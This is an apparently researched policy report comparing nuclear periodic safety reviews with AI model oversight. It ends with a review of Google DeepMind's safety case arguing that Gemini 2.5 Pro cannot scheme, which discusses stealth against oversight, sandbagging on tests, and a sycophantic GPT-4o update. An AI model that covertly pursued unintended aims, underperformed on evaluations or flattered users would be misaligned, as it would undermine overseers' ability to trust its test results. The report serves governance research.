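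The predictions now included cracks that spread from brick to brick. In January 2020, after EDF had written the case, new inspection results arrived from Reactor 4. ONR's graphite inspector asked the company to recalculate the predictions for Reactor 3, rather than apply a cut-off date as in a PSR, because the new data bore directly on whether the reactor could run safely. Advisers independent of EDF also made their own predictions, which agreed well with the company's.

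While analysing the effects of earthquakes, EDF's engineers had realised that their model of the core did not properly capture the rocking of the building, and that the keys joining the ends of the bricks might be up to 45% weaker than they had assumed. Together with more cautious assumptions about the building, these corrections greatly increased the number of keys they expected an earthquake to overload. ONR's inspector pressed EDF on whether the overloaded keys could crack more bricks during the earthquake itself. EDF estimated that up to 100 more bricks could develop two or more cracks. With the 49 it expected by the end of the period, the total would be about 150, half the 300 that its analysis showed the core could tolerate.

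Loose pieces of graphite were another concern because they might lodge and restrict cooling of the fuel. EDF reviewed every fragment inspectors had seen and found that fragments came loose only when the crack around them had opened significantly. ONR still required the safety case to assume that a partial blockage might happen once in 10,000 years.

An obvious objection to the restart was that raising a limit after exceeding it can be a way of explaining away a problem. EDF had raised the tolerance level from 700 cracked bricks to 1,331 and abolished the lower limit. It was now asking to run the reactor until there might be 781 cracked bricks, more than the old tolerance level allowed.

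ONR's comparison of the predicted core with the one EDF had analysed answers much of this objection:

| Cracked bricks | Predicted after 6 months | Predicted after 12 months | Tolerance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 781 | 943 | 1,331 |
| One crack, open 6–12 mm | 109 | 224 | 831 |
| One crack, open more than 12 mm | 22 | 28 | 200 |
| Two cracks | 40 | 54 | 200 |
| Three or more cracks | 9 | 14 | 100 |

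A brick with one crack open by less than 6 mm behaves almost like an intact brick. The last four rows add up to about 180 bricks that could noticeably distort the core after six months. At the tolerance level, all 1,331 bricks were of these more serious kinds. The new limit was therefore higher, but it also rested on a more informative comparison than a single count.

ONR's graphite inspector nevertheless had reservations, and ONR published them. The new case, unlike earlier ones, showed no margin beyond the tolerance level. The inspector thought the whole method was "approaching its limit of viability" and that any case for running longer would have to identify the main uncertainties and calculate their combined effect.

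ONR's *ONR gives permission for return to service at Hunterston B* (2020) therefore allowed Reactor 3 to run only until its total output reached 16.425 terawatt-days, about six months' operation. A terawatt-day is the energy from a trillion watts running for a day, and the reactor produced slightly under half of one in a year at 80% power. Limiting output rather than calendar time made sense because irradiation damages the graphite, and the core hardly ages while the reactor is idle.

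Reactor 4 had gone through the same process a year earlier. Its inspection in October 2018 found cracking within the limit, but ONR still required a new safety case before the reactor could restart. ONR then allowed it to run for about four months, which would bring it to roughly the state Reactor 3 had reached in March 2018. ONR said the reactor's longer-term condition "remains uncertain", according to World Nuclear News' *EDF Energy gets go-ahead to restart Hunterston B Reactor 4*.

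| ONR's permission | Reactor | Total output allowed (terawatt-days) | Approximate running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4 | 16.025 | 4 months |
| August 2020 | 3 | 16.425 | 6 months |
| April 2021 | 3 | 16.7 | 6 months |
| April 2021 | 4 | 16.52 | 6 months |

Nuclear Engineering International reported that the April 2021 permissions were for a final period before EDF began to remove the fuel. The station had stopped generating by May 2022, according to ONR's *Compliance with the Convention on Nuclear Safety Obligations* (2023), so it closed before the 2023 date planned at the time of the PSR.

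The final limit for Reactor 3, 16.7 terawatt-days, was the same output limit as in the 2017 safety case. EDF eventually reached the end of the range it had first proposed, but it had to justify the last year or so of running in two stages, with an inspection and a new safety case between them. The method continued after Hunterston B at two later stations, Heysham 2 and Torness, where EDF needed a new case because the leading reactors were approaching their output limit, according to ONR's graphite assessment for those stations.

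### The re-check that Japan did not finish

The first three units at Fukushima Daiichi received their construction permits in the late 1960s. Their designers thought the area had little seismic activity, and allowed for a peak ground acceleration of 265 gal, or about 27% of the acceleration due to gravity. The parliamentary commission that investigated the accident called this "a remarkably low earthquake resistance" in *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012).

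In 2006, Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission revised its guidelines on designing reactors for earthquakes. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), then required operators to check existing plants against the new version. This "back-check" resembled the part of a PSR in which the operator compares an old plant with modern standards, but it covered only earthquakes and the hazards that come with them.

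The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), submitted an interim report on Unit 5 in March 2008. TEPCO assumed a peak acceleration of 600 gal, more than double the original figure, and declared the unit safe. The report covered the reactor building and only seven of the many important pieces of safety equipment. NISA accepted it in 2009. In June that year, TEPCO submitted similarly limited reports on the other five units.

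June 2009 was also the official deadline for finishing the back-check. TEPCO decided internally, without the regulator's agreement, to postpone it to January 2016. The re-check of one group of hazards would then have ended about ten years after the new guidelines came out, which is the normal interval between complete PSRs.

TEPCO had learned from the interim work that it needed to make many reinforcements, but by 11 March 2011 it had made none to Units 1, 2 or 3. The Diet commission found that NISA knew the plant needed both the reinforcements and the full check, but left TEPCO to act on its own initiative and did not supervise its progress properly. TEPCO says the delay arose because two written orders from NISA made further geological surveys and revised analyses necessary. That may explain why the analysis took longer, but not why TEPCO made no reinforcements to those units in the meantime.

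The commission blamed the industry's influence over its regulator. NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. From 2010, as the regulators moved towards binding rules on severe accidents, the operators lobbied them through their trade federation to slow the process. They wanted to avoid upgrades that would interrupt existing reactors' operation and feared new rules would weaken their position in lawsuits.

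### Two estimates of the tsunami

Fukushima Daiichi's designers planned for a tsunami of 3.1 m, the height recorded at a nearby port after the Chilean earthquake of 1960. They had no records of large tsunamis at the site itself. According to the IAEA's 2015 report on the accident, TEPCO later reassessed the figure several times, although no Japanese rule required it to.

TEPCO based these reassessments on a method that the Japan Society of Civil Engineers had published in 2002. The method relied on historical records and assumed that no earthquake large enough to cause a tsunami would occur off Fukushima in the Japan Trench, a deep undersea fault zone. In 2009 TEPCO used it to calculate a maximum tsunami height of 6.1 m. In response, the company raised the motors of the pumps that remove leftover heat from the reactors, but did nothing to keep water away from the emergency diesel generators.

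TEPCO also made trial calculations outside this method. In one, between 2007 and 2009, its engineers used a government earthquake research body's model, which did not depend only on past tsunamis at the site. They assumed a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off the Fukushima coast and calculated that the water could reach around 15 m. The main buildings stood about 10 m above sea level, so water that high would flood them.

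TEPCO and NISA both decided that the result needed further study. TEPCO and other companies asked the Society of Civil Engineers to review which earthquakes its method should assume, and the society was still working on this in March 2011. TEPCO took no interim precautions, and NISA did not require any.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant's external power supply. The tsunami that followed was about as high as the trial calculation had predicted, and it destroyed the emergency generators and electrical equipment needed to cool the reactors. The cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 overheated and suffered severe damage, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

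It was reasonable to ask for a second opinion on the 15 m estimate, because the accepted method gave less than half that height and Japanese seismologists had not agreed that the very largest earthquakes could occur off their coast. The error was leaving the plant unprotected while waiting for the experts to agree. TEPCO could have made the generator rooms watertight or moved some equipment uphill without settling which model was right. The Diet commission found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electrical power. It concluded that the accident was foreseeable and preventable, and a study by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace also found it preventable.

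Finishing the back-check on time may not have prevented the accident. The 2006 guidelines covered tsunamis only briefly and contained no specific criteria. If TEPCO had finished by June 2009 using the standard method, it would probably have prepared for a wave of about 6 m, and the tsunami would still have flooded the buildings.

The missing earthquake reinforcements may not have been decisive either. The IAEA found no sign that the shaking had caused notable damage to safety equipment, even though it was considerably stronger than the designers had allowed for. The Diet commission thought the earthquake might have caused a small coolant leak in Unit 1, but it reported in 2012, when nobody could yet inspect the relevant pipes, and the IAEA had three more years of evidence. If the IAEA is right, the most important failure was that TEPCO and NISA did not act on the tsunami estimate, which the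 back-check did not require them to do.

### Japan's duty to upgrade existing plants

The Diet commission recommended rules for upgrading old reactors to current standards (backfitting) and criteria for deciding when a reactor should close instead. Japan amended its reactor law in 2012 and replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, whose stricter requirements took effect in July 2013. These apply to existing plants as well as new ones, and the authority can order an operator whose plant does not meet them to stop using it or make changes.

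TEPCO has had to go through this process itself. In early 2017 the authority was examining whether Units 6 and 7 at the company's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, built long before the accident, met the new requirements. TEPCO (2017) admitted that at one meeting that February it could not clearly explain a point about the plant's earthquake-resistant building. The new law required the company to satisfy the regulator before it could restart the units, whereas under the old arrangements NISA had accepted TEPCO's incomplete interim report on Fukushima Daiichi while the reactors there kept running.

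This duty is stricter than its British counterpart in one way. A British operator can leave a shortfall against modern standards if fixing it would be grossly disproportionate, while a Japanese operator has to meet the requirements. But the duty applies only once the regulator has put new knowledge into a requirement. TEPCO's 15 m estimate was a trial calculation that no Japanese standard had adopted, so a duty to meet current standards would not, by itself, have forced the company to build for it.

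### What the comparison supports

At Hunterston B, EDF had agreed in advance on a limit for cracking, regularly inspected the core to measure it, and needed ONR's agreement to restart. ONR never had to order a shutdown. At Fukushima Daiichi, nobody had decided what tsunami estimate would require TEPCO to shut down or protect the reactors, and missing the back-check deadline had no consequence. ONR also published its inspector's doubts about the Hunterston restart, whereas NISA neither disclosed nor kept records of its evaluations of Fukushima's tsunami defences, so outsiders could not have known there was anything to object to.

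EDF's output limit tracked the process that damages graphite, much as the margins that Buhl and colleagues propose would track an AI model's further training and improvement. A measurement as useful as the crack count is hard to find for AI. Engineers could calculate how a given number of cracks would affect the control rod channels, but a developer who sees a model's score on a test of dangerous skills rise by ten points may not be able to calculate how much more harm would follow.

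Fukushima is closer to the discovery of a new jailbreak, if the new risk estimate is disputed and people keep using the model while experts investigate. More frequent reviews would help little if the reviewers could respond to each alarming result by commissioning another study. A developer would do more to avoid TEPCO's mistake by deciding beforehand what it will do while a risk estimate is in dispute, such as restricting access to the model until the dispute is resolved.

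These two cases cannot establish that the British system is safer, because they were chosen for their different outcomes and involved very different hazards. Engineers had expected the graphite to crack and could watch it get worse on camera over several years, but they could not inspect a future tsunami. ONR might also have found it harder to keep a reactor shut if the evidence had been a disputed calculation, or if the plant had had 30 years left to run instead of five.

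Hunterston B's safe operation after 2018 does not prove that EDF's calculations were right either. The main test of the new safety case would have been an earthquake of a size expected once in 10,000 years. Reactor 3 ran for about a year after its restart, and the chance of no such earthquake in that time was about 99.99%, whether or not the control rods would have gone in during one.

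## France's fleet-wide review and the American decision not to hold one

France and the United States both run large fleets of reactors, but only France requires periodic safety reviews. French reviewers study each reactor design once, then check every reactor of that design. American inspectors watch each plant continuously instead of holding a full review. AI developers face a comparable choice because they often build many products on one trained model.

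### One review for the design, another for each reactor

The French government authorises nuclear plants for an unlimited period, but a 2006 law requires operators to review them every ten years. EDF operates the fleet, and its British arm ran Hunterston B. The regulator was the Nuclear Safety Authority (ASN) until January 2025, when it merged with most of IRSN, its technical adviser, to form ASNR.

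EDF's 32 oldest reactors, each producing about 900 megawatts of electricity (MWe), entered service between 1977 and 1987. Their fourth review is especially important because their designers assumed a 40-year life, according to ASN (2021).

EDF and the regulator, ASN, split this review into two phases because the reactors have similar designs, according to ASN's *Nuclear Power Plants Going Beyond 40 Years* (2021). In the generic phase, EDF studied matters common to all 32 reactors, such as accidents and ageing, and ASN decided which improvements they all needed. In the specific phase, EDF applies the results to each reactor and studies its particular features, especially its location.

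In the generic phase, for example, EDF justified ten more years' use of all defect-free steel vessels that hold reactor cores. In the specific phase, it still has to inspect every vessel, and those with known manufacturing defects need their own studies. Most work on earthquakes and other hazards also belongs to this phase, because the hazards differ from site to site.

The comparison with modern standards takes place mainly in the generic phase. EDF used the safety objectives of the newest reactors, such as the EPR at Flamanville, as its reference. The older reactors will not become as safe as the EPR, partly because the EPR's buildings have a better layout. But EDF can add some of the EPR's features to them, such as a way to cool molten fuel that has escaped the reactor vessel.

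For each reactor, the specific phase begins with an outage of about six months, during which EDF inspects the reactor and makes most of the improvements. EDF then submits a concluding report, the authorities hold a public inquiry, and the regulator sets the conditions for the reactor's continued operation. EDF must finish the remaining improvements within five years of the report, or six for the first seven reactors. ASN allowed the delay because EDF's suppliers could not do good work on so many reactors at once, and operators needed time to learn how the modified plants behaved.

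### How much of the ten years the process fills

| | 900 MWe reactors | 1,300 MWe reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reactors | 32 | 20 |
| Regulator's position on the objectives | 2016 | 2019 |
| Decision ending the generic phase | 23 February 2021 | 1 July 2025 |
| Reactor-by-reactor phase | 2020–2031 | Outages 2026–2034 |
| Time allowed for remaining improvements | Five or six years after the report | Usually six years after the outage |
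| End of the last improvements | About 2036 | 2040 |

For the 900 MWe reactors, the generic phase began in 2013, when EDF proposed the objectives, and took seven to eight years, about three-quarters of the ten-year interval between reviews. With up to five more years for improvements, the process takes 12 or 13 years, compared with five in ONR's indicative British timetable. For the whole series, it runs from 2013 to about 2036, which is more than two intervals.

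If EDF takes the full five years to make the improvements from a reactor's latest review, the reactor runs for half the interval between reviews before all of them are in place. EDF planned to finish within three years at most reactors, but ASN later moved to give it more time, according to World Nuclear News' *ASN to extend deadline for upgrades to 900 MWe reactors*.

Successive reviews therefore overlap. ASN set out its position on the objectives of the fifth review in December 2024, according to ASNR. By then, 14 of the 32 reactors had not yet reached their fourth review, on EDF's 2021 schedule. Tricastin 1, the first reactor in the series, should have its fifth review in 2030, a year before Chinon B4 has its fourth. The regulator has narrowed the fifth review to take account of the recent work. EDF will concentrate on ageing, compliance and the effects of climate change, and will not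 reassess every hazard.

A generic decision can also be old by the time EDF applies it. Chinon B4's review will come ten years after the February 2021 decision. ASN reduced this problem by setting some deadlines for the whole series. For example, EDF has until the end of 2027 to replace insulation that could release fibres in an accident, so this work is due at Chinon B4 before its 2031 outage.

Several of the first reactors had the opposite problem, because their outages came before ASN's generic decision. When members of the public asked whether the decision had come too late, ASN replied that the outage was only one step, and that it would not decide on Tricastin 1's continued operation until the end of 2022. This is a fair answer about the legal decision, but EDF still had to plan those outages without knowing all of ASN's requirements.

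EDF and the regulator, ASNR, followed the same method for the 20 reactors of 1,300 MWe. The public could comment on EDF's plans from January to September 2024 and on ASNR's draft decision in May and June 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *French regulator says 1300 MW units can operate beyond 40 years*. On 1 July 2025, ASNR concluded that EDF's measures and ASNR's additional requirements made ten more years of operation possible, though each reactor still needs its own review.

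Nearly 160 engineers and researchers spent more than 180,000 hours over five years on the technical assessment behind that decision, according to ASNR's *1300 MWe Nuclear Reactors*. That is about 9,000 hours for each of the 20 reactors, not counting EDF's own studies. The regulator could hardly have had the staff to repeat the whole assessment for every reactor.

### Why the United States requires no periodic review

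The United States once had a programme similar to a PSR. In 1977, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to examine how far older plants differed from current standards and whether the differences affected safety. It later moved many of the issues into a programme for problems common to several plants. In the early 1990s, while writing its rules on licence renewal, the NRC considered a comprehensive review to bring each plant closer to current standards, but decided that its existing programmes already protected the public adequately.

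The NRC defended this decision in *Periodic Safety Review*, a paper it prepared around 2010 for a visiting IAEA team. Its case rests largely on continuous inspection. Two or three resident inspectors work full-time at each plant, supported by visiting specialists. The NRC estimated that each plant received 6,000 to 10,000 hours of inspection a year. That is roughly as much time every year as the French experts spent per reactor on the generic assessment of the 1,300 MWe series, although the two figures cover different kinds of work.

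A regulator that inspects continuously can warn operators quickly. On 28 March 2010, a reactor shut down automatically in an incident involving the control power for a circuit breaker, and the NRC warned other operators 17 days later. The NRC also assesses each plant's performance every year, and operators must update their main safety analysis every two years.

To impose a new requirement on a plant, the NRC must follow the backfit rule, section 50.109 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR). A backfit is a change to a plant's equipment, design, procedures or organisation that results from a new or reinterpreted requirement. The NRC must impose a backfit if the plant needs it to comply with existing rules or to protect the public adequately. It can also redefine what counts as adequate protection. In these cases it does not have to show that the benefit justifies the cost.

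For any other backfit, NRC must show that the change would substantially increase overall protection and that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs. An American operator can leave its plant alone until NRC makes that case, whereas a British operator must justify leaving a shortfall. A British operator might have to make an improvement that costs three times the value of the harm it averts, but NRC would find it hard to justify the same improvement as a backfit unless adequate protection required it.

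The rule has not prevented large changes. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 showed that one event could disable several safety systems, the NRC issued new fire protection requirements in 1981. It also required backup shutdown systems after the automatic shutdown failed twice at Salem Unit 1 in 1983. Both requirements followed incidents. A PSR is meant to find such weaknesses before an incident exposes them, though it is not guaranteed to.

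Licence renewal is the nearest American equivalent to a scheduled review. An initial licence lasts up to 40 years, and the NRC can renew it for up to 20 years at a time. The applicant must show how it will manage ageing, especially in long-lived parts such as the reactor vessel, cables and buried pipes, and assess environmental effects. It does not have to compare the whole design with current standards.

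Renewals are also far apart. The two reactors at the Hatch plant in Georgia received their first extension in 2002, according to World Nuclear News' *Georgia nuclear power plant cleared for 80-year operating life*. The latest renewal took less than 12 months and allows them to run until 2054 and 2058, Nuclear Engineering International reports. A French reactor would have two or three PSRs between those two renewals.

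NRC says it renewed 13 reactor licences in 2025, each for another 20 years. The renewal process may soon change. Power Magazine reports that NRC has proposed a broad rule that covers licence renewal and would restrict when the agency can require design changes during construction.

### Do the American programmes achieve the same ends?

The NRC claimed in its paper that its programmes achieved the objectives of a PSR. Its staff compared the programmes with the IAEA's 14 safety factors and the overall assessment, and found no significant gaps. They also read four foreign regulators' evaluations of PSRs and one operator's summary. These reports raised 51 issues, including ageing, fire and earthquake risks, and the NRC found that all were in areas it already dealt with.

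This is useful evidence, but limited. NRC was assessing its own system, and called its reading of the foreign reports "high-level". The staff did not have access to the operators' full reviews. Finding that two regulators work on the same subjects does not show that they require the same improvements. NRC's detailed comparison also contained several admissions:

| Subject | What NRC relied on | What NRC acknowledged |
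|---|---|---|
| Plant design | Inspection of selected components every three years | It had not historically reviewed international standards and practices |
| Hazards | Analysis at first licensing, a later study and regular inspections | The later study was a one-off |
| Probabilistic safety assessment | Every plant had one | Operators did not have to keep it up to date |
| Organisation | Performance indicators and inspection findings | It did not review the organisation itself |
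| Overall safety | Annual assessments | Nobody wrote a ten-yearly assessment of the whole plant |

The one-off hazard study is the most worrying of these because hazard estimates can change long after a plant opens, as the estimated tsunami height did at Fukushima. The paper predates that accident, so it does not cover the NRC's response to it.

The main objection to the American claim is that no single review compares the whole plant with modern standards. Inspectors mostly check whether a plant meets its existing requirements, so a plant can pass every inspection while its design falls further behind newer designs. The NRC updates its requirements one subject at a time, so it may miss weaknesses that matter only in combination.

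In its draft guide DS535, the IAEA considers routine and special reviews "generally not sufficiently comprehensive" to meet its requirement for systematic assessment. But it also accepts continuous programmes that achieve the same outcomes as a periodic safety review, so the disagreement is mainly about whether the American programmes are broad enough.

Two other countries found reasons to add a PSR to methods like America's. Canada used to rely on inspections and five-year licences, according to the IAEA's *Use of Periodic Safety Review for Long Term Operation*. Canada introduced PSRs when operators wanted to run plants beyond their design lives, then made the reviews a regular requirement and lengthened licences to ten years.

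Spain is an even closer comparison, because six of its seven reactors use American technology. Its ageing programme follows the NRC's approach to licence renewal, but operators must also carry out a PSR every ten years. The PSR covers subjects that the ageing programme does not, including outdated standards and knowledge. Spain uses the review to improve its continuous programmes rather than replace them.

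The choices of Canada and Spain suggest that regulators familiar with continuous oversight saw something missing from it, although they do not prove that PSRs prevent accidents. NRC called a regular, in-depth look at the whole plant "beneficial", but considered its annual assessments sufficient. The paper's only recommendation was that NRC could study the findings of other countries' PSRs more systematically, which would give it some of the benefit without requiring PSRs itself.

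### Applying the two methods to models with a shared base

AI developers often train one large model, called a base model, and make several variants from it. They may train it further for a particular task (fine-tuning) or give it different instructions, tools and safeguards.

An American-style regulator would watch each variant in use, collect incident reports and warn other developers promptly. This suits products that change within weeks, and it can reveal problems nobody predicted. But the NRC's inspectors start from a full licensing review and detailed requirements for each plant. Without a similar review and requirements for AI, inspectors would see how a model behaved but have little to judge it against. They might also overlook a missing requirement. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy before its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, so an inspector who checked only that the company had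 run its usual tests could have found nothing wrong.

A backfit rule would also make it harder to justify the cost of new safeguards for short-lived models. If a developer plans to replace a model in three months, a new safeguard has less time to prevent harm. The developer could make the same argument for each later model. In its guidance, ONR guards against a similar argument from nuclear operators who say their plant will soon close.

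Under the French pattern, the developer would review the base model thoroughly once and then hold a smaller review of each variant. Suppose the base review takes 1,000 hours and each smaller one takes 100. Twenty variants would need 1,000 + (20 × 100) = 3,000 hours, compared with 22,000 if the developer repeated both reviews for every variant. Two variants would need 1,200 hours instead of 2,200, so the method saves less time if the developer replaces the base model after only a few variants.

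The generic review might cover the training data, the protection of the weights against theft, and any dangerous knowledge in the base model. The smaller reviews would cover each variant's tools, users and safeguards. For example, a customer service assistant and a coding agent might share weights, but only the agent might be able to delete a company's files.

In DS535, the IAEA recommends a generic review only for the safety factors, or parts of them, that are similar across the units. Applied to AI, this means that variants can share a review only if the developer can list the differences between them and show a limit on how far those differences could alter the properties the safety case depends on.

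Reactors that share an original design can still need separate generic reviews. EDF's reactors all descend from an initial design by the American company Westinghouse, according to Nuclear Engineering International, yet France held a separate generic review for the 1,300 MWe series. The regulator asked for further evidence about the seals on those reactors' equipment hatches, among other things. Likewise, a successor to an AI model would need a new generic review, even if its developer had reused much of the training method.

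A developer can usually list what it changed in its own model variants, but showing that the effects are bounded is much harder. OpenAI knew what had gone into the GPT-4o update but did not foresee the combined result. The amount of retraining is a poor guide to the size of the effects, since a little fine-tuning can weaken the refusals a safety case relies on. Reactor engineers have an easier task because they can often calculate how a different pump or flood wall will affect the rest of the plant.

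The developer could set the limits by testing. If the generic safety case assumed that the model refused at least 99% of one kind of dangerous request, each variant would have to reach 99% on the same test. A variant that scored 95% would need its own justification for that claim, much as a French reactor vessel with a manufacturing defect needs its own study. The developer could keep the parts of the generic case that did not depend on refusals. The developer would still need some tests beyond these, because a variant could pass every listed test and have a new fault that none of them measured.

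If the developer publishes the weights, other people can make variants that it never sees. The developer cannot list or limit how these variants differ from the model it released, so its generic review would justify claims only about that model. The European Union's lighter treatment of similar models, covered in a later section, also depends on how a developer shows that two models are similar enough.

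## The safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro and its outside review

Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025. By 9 May, its researchers had published a safety case for the model. They argued that it lacked the abilities needed to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. An outside team published a critical assessment in April 2026, after Google DeepMind had released at least three newer models.

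### The argument from inability

Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) set out the case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. Their top-level claim was that a particular model in a particular setting "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", meaning that its aims differed from those its developers intended. They therefore did not have to prove that the model's aims were good, which is harder.

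Phuong and colleagues argue that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. They also argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), a summary of the model and its tests, defines stealth as the ability to get round basic oversight, and situational awareness as the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting in which the model runs.

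Write *H* for severe harm through scheming, *S* for sufficient stealth and *A* for sufficient situational awareness. The argument is then:

if *H*, then both *S* and *A*; but not *S*, or not *A*; therefore not *H*.

The argument is valid, so the strength of its conclusion depends on the evidence for the two premises. The case requires only that the model lack one of the two abilities, so it could still hold if a later model gained the other.

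Phuong and colleagues supported their claim about what a model would need to cause harm with earlier research and their own analysis of three threats, in which a model used internally sabotages the company's code, research or decisions. They also compared the model with human employees, reasoning that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill.

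The researchers relied on tests for the claim about Gemini. In each of five stealth tests, the model had to achieve an objective without arousing suspicion, and the researchers compared its scores with people's. Eleven other tests measured situational awareness, mostly by checking whether the model noticed and dealt with a restriction in the computer system it was using.

Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of the five stealth tests and two of the eleven situational awareness tests. It failed all 50 attempts on eight of the situational awareness tests. The stealth results were less reassuring because the model succeeded in about 45% and 35% of attempts on its two best stealth tests, rates that Google DeepMind described as similar to human performance.

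### Six reviewers, one day a week

The outside review is *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). The six reviewers came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Each spent about one day a week on the review for three months. The total was about 78 days, which they count as roughly four person-months.

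The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind. The company clarified the top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but the published review contains no reply from it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked more closely with Anthropic when reviewing that company's reports, which the next section covers.

Barrett and colleagues thought that Phuong and colleagues had argued clearly and designed thoughtful tests, and commended them for publishing the tests for others to use. They also found the case more open about its possible weaknesses than most public justifications for releasing advanced models. In their view, the gaps they found reflected the state of the field and were not unique to Google DeepMind.

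The reviewers used a method called Assurance 2.0, in which they look for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a step in the argument. The developer must answer each one or assess the remaining risk and explain why it is acceptable. Phuong and colleagues had listed many defeaters themselves, including that an AI model may act faster than its human overseers and that a company may supervise AI less closely to save money. They still expected the case to hold in the near future, but did not estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable.

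### An incomplete description and an unproven premise

The safety case does not fully describe the system it covers. Phuong and colleagues wrote about "internal deployment" but did not specify whether that meant Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They also did not list the tools the model could use, the people who would supervise it, or what would happen to the safety case when the company updated the model. The reviewers therefore wrote their own description of the system, with eleven components, including memory, access controls and human approval. By their account, Google DeepMind tested only one of these, the language model.

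Phuong and colleagues did not define severe harm either. Elsewhere, Google DeepMind had deliberately left the threshold open, writing that society should decide it. The reviewers needed a working definition, so they chose losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. A regulator could dispute these numbers, but nobody can check whether the claim is true without a definition.

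The reviewers also found that Phuong and colleagues had not established what severe harm requires. The comparison with employees assumes that ordinary oversight prevents people from causing such harm. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both incidents, one bad change got past the ordinary checks without any deception.

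These examples are not conclusive, because both were accidents, whereas Phuong and colleagues were mainly concerned with deliberate, covert harm. Knight Capital's loss was also less than half the reviewers' threshold. But CrowdStrike's update shows that a single change by people with privileged access can cause severe harm under ordinary oversight, and the top claim covered any severe harm by a misaligned model, not only harm through scheming.

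The cited research also gave limited support. Barrett and colleagues concluded that it showed that situational awareness is relevant to safety and a matter of degree, but not that "basic" awareness is the minimum needed for severe harm. A model's surroundings can also make up for an ability it lacks. For example, if staff give the model confidential documents about their computer systems, it has less to work out for itself.

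### What the tests could support

The reviewers judged that the test results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro performed poorly on these tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests followed the same pattern, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. They judged that only two of the five stealth tests provided meaningful evidence for the safety case.

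A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Phuong and colleagues acknowledged this possibility but did not rule it out. The reasoning may be circular, because a model able to recognise a test and hide its abilities would be the kind of model the tests are meant to detect.

Even without sandbagging, 50 failures don't rule out occasional success. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that a model fails all 50 is (1 − *p*)^50. With a success rate of 5%, that chance is about 8%, so a model could quite easily fail every attempt and still succeed about 50 times in the next 1,000. The reviewers note that engineers typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm, and that no known method can do this by testing behaviour alone.

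The reviewers made all these criticisms on the assumption that Google DeepMind used the case to decide whether to release the model or use it internally. They could not tell whether it had, or whether the case was exploratory research, and they chose to apply the stricter standard. The company's documents support both readings. It reported the test results among its release safety checks, but in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) it called this research nascent and did not tie the results to explicit criteria for accepting risk. If the case was only research, the missing details about staff and tools are easier to excuse, but the objections to the premise and the tests still apply.

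### Three months of work, nearly a year before publication

Phuong and colleagues said that their case would also cover Gemini 2.5 Pro's "immediate successors" within four months. The reviewers objected that this limit was informal and had no measurable criteria to support it. The developer was also working to improve its models' planning and understanding of their surroundings, because these abilities make a product more useful. Each improvement could undermine a safety case that depended on the model lacking these abilities.

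The published documents lagged behind the model from the beginning. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had still not published a model card, although a spokesperson had said a week earlier that one was forthcoming. Google DeepMind published the first edition of the card on 16 April and said a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". The later dates in this table come from the company's documents and the review.

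| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late March 2025 | Google DeepMind releases Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 16 April 2025 | It publishes the first model card |
| Early May 2025 | It publishes the safety case and releases an updated version of the model |
| 1 August 2025 | It publishes a model card for a successor, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
| Early September 2025 | The safety case's four months end |
| November 2025 | Google DeepMind publishes its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro |
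| February 2026 | It publishes a model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 27 April 2026 | The reviewers date their preprint |

The review therefore came out almost twelve months after the safety case and more than seven months after the case's four-month time limit expired. The reviewers' work took only three months, but they do not give its dates. The other nine months may have included time before they started, as well as time spent writing and preparing to publish. If they had started when the case came out, they would have finished the three months' work in early August, a month before the time limit.

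Six people working full-time might have done 13 days' work each in under three weeks rather than three months, provided they did not have to wait for each other or for the developer. The reviewers saw many of the problems on first reading. They write that if they had been working closely with Google DeepMind, they could have quickly rejected the case and asked for the missing information. Instead, they spent time producing their own substitutes for it.

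The review came late, and by April 2026 its findings about Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores had little bearing on Google DeepMind's current models. But its criticisms of the method still applied, because the company had used the same reasoning about stealth and situational awareness, and tests from the same set, for Gemini 3 Pro. Reviewers of fast-changing models may do best to examine the shared method thoroughly and use quicker checks for each model's results, as in France's two-phase reactor reviews.

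### The assumption that covers models between tests

Google DeepMind also uses the results from one model to clear others it has tested less fully. Its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for severe risks, defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra protection. The company sets an alert threshold well below each critical level. If a tested model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular test will stay below the critical level.

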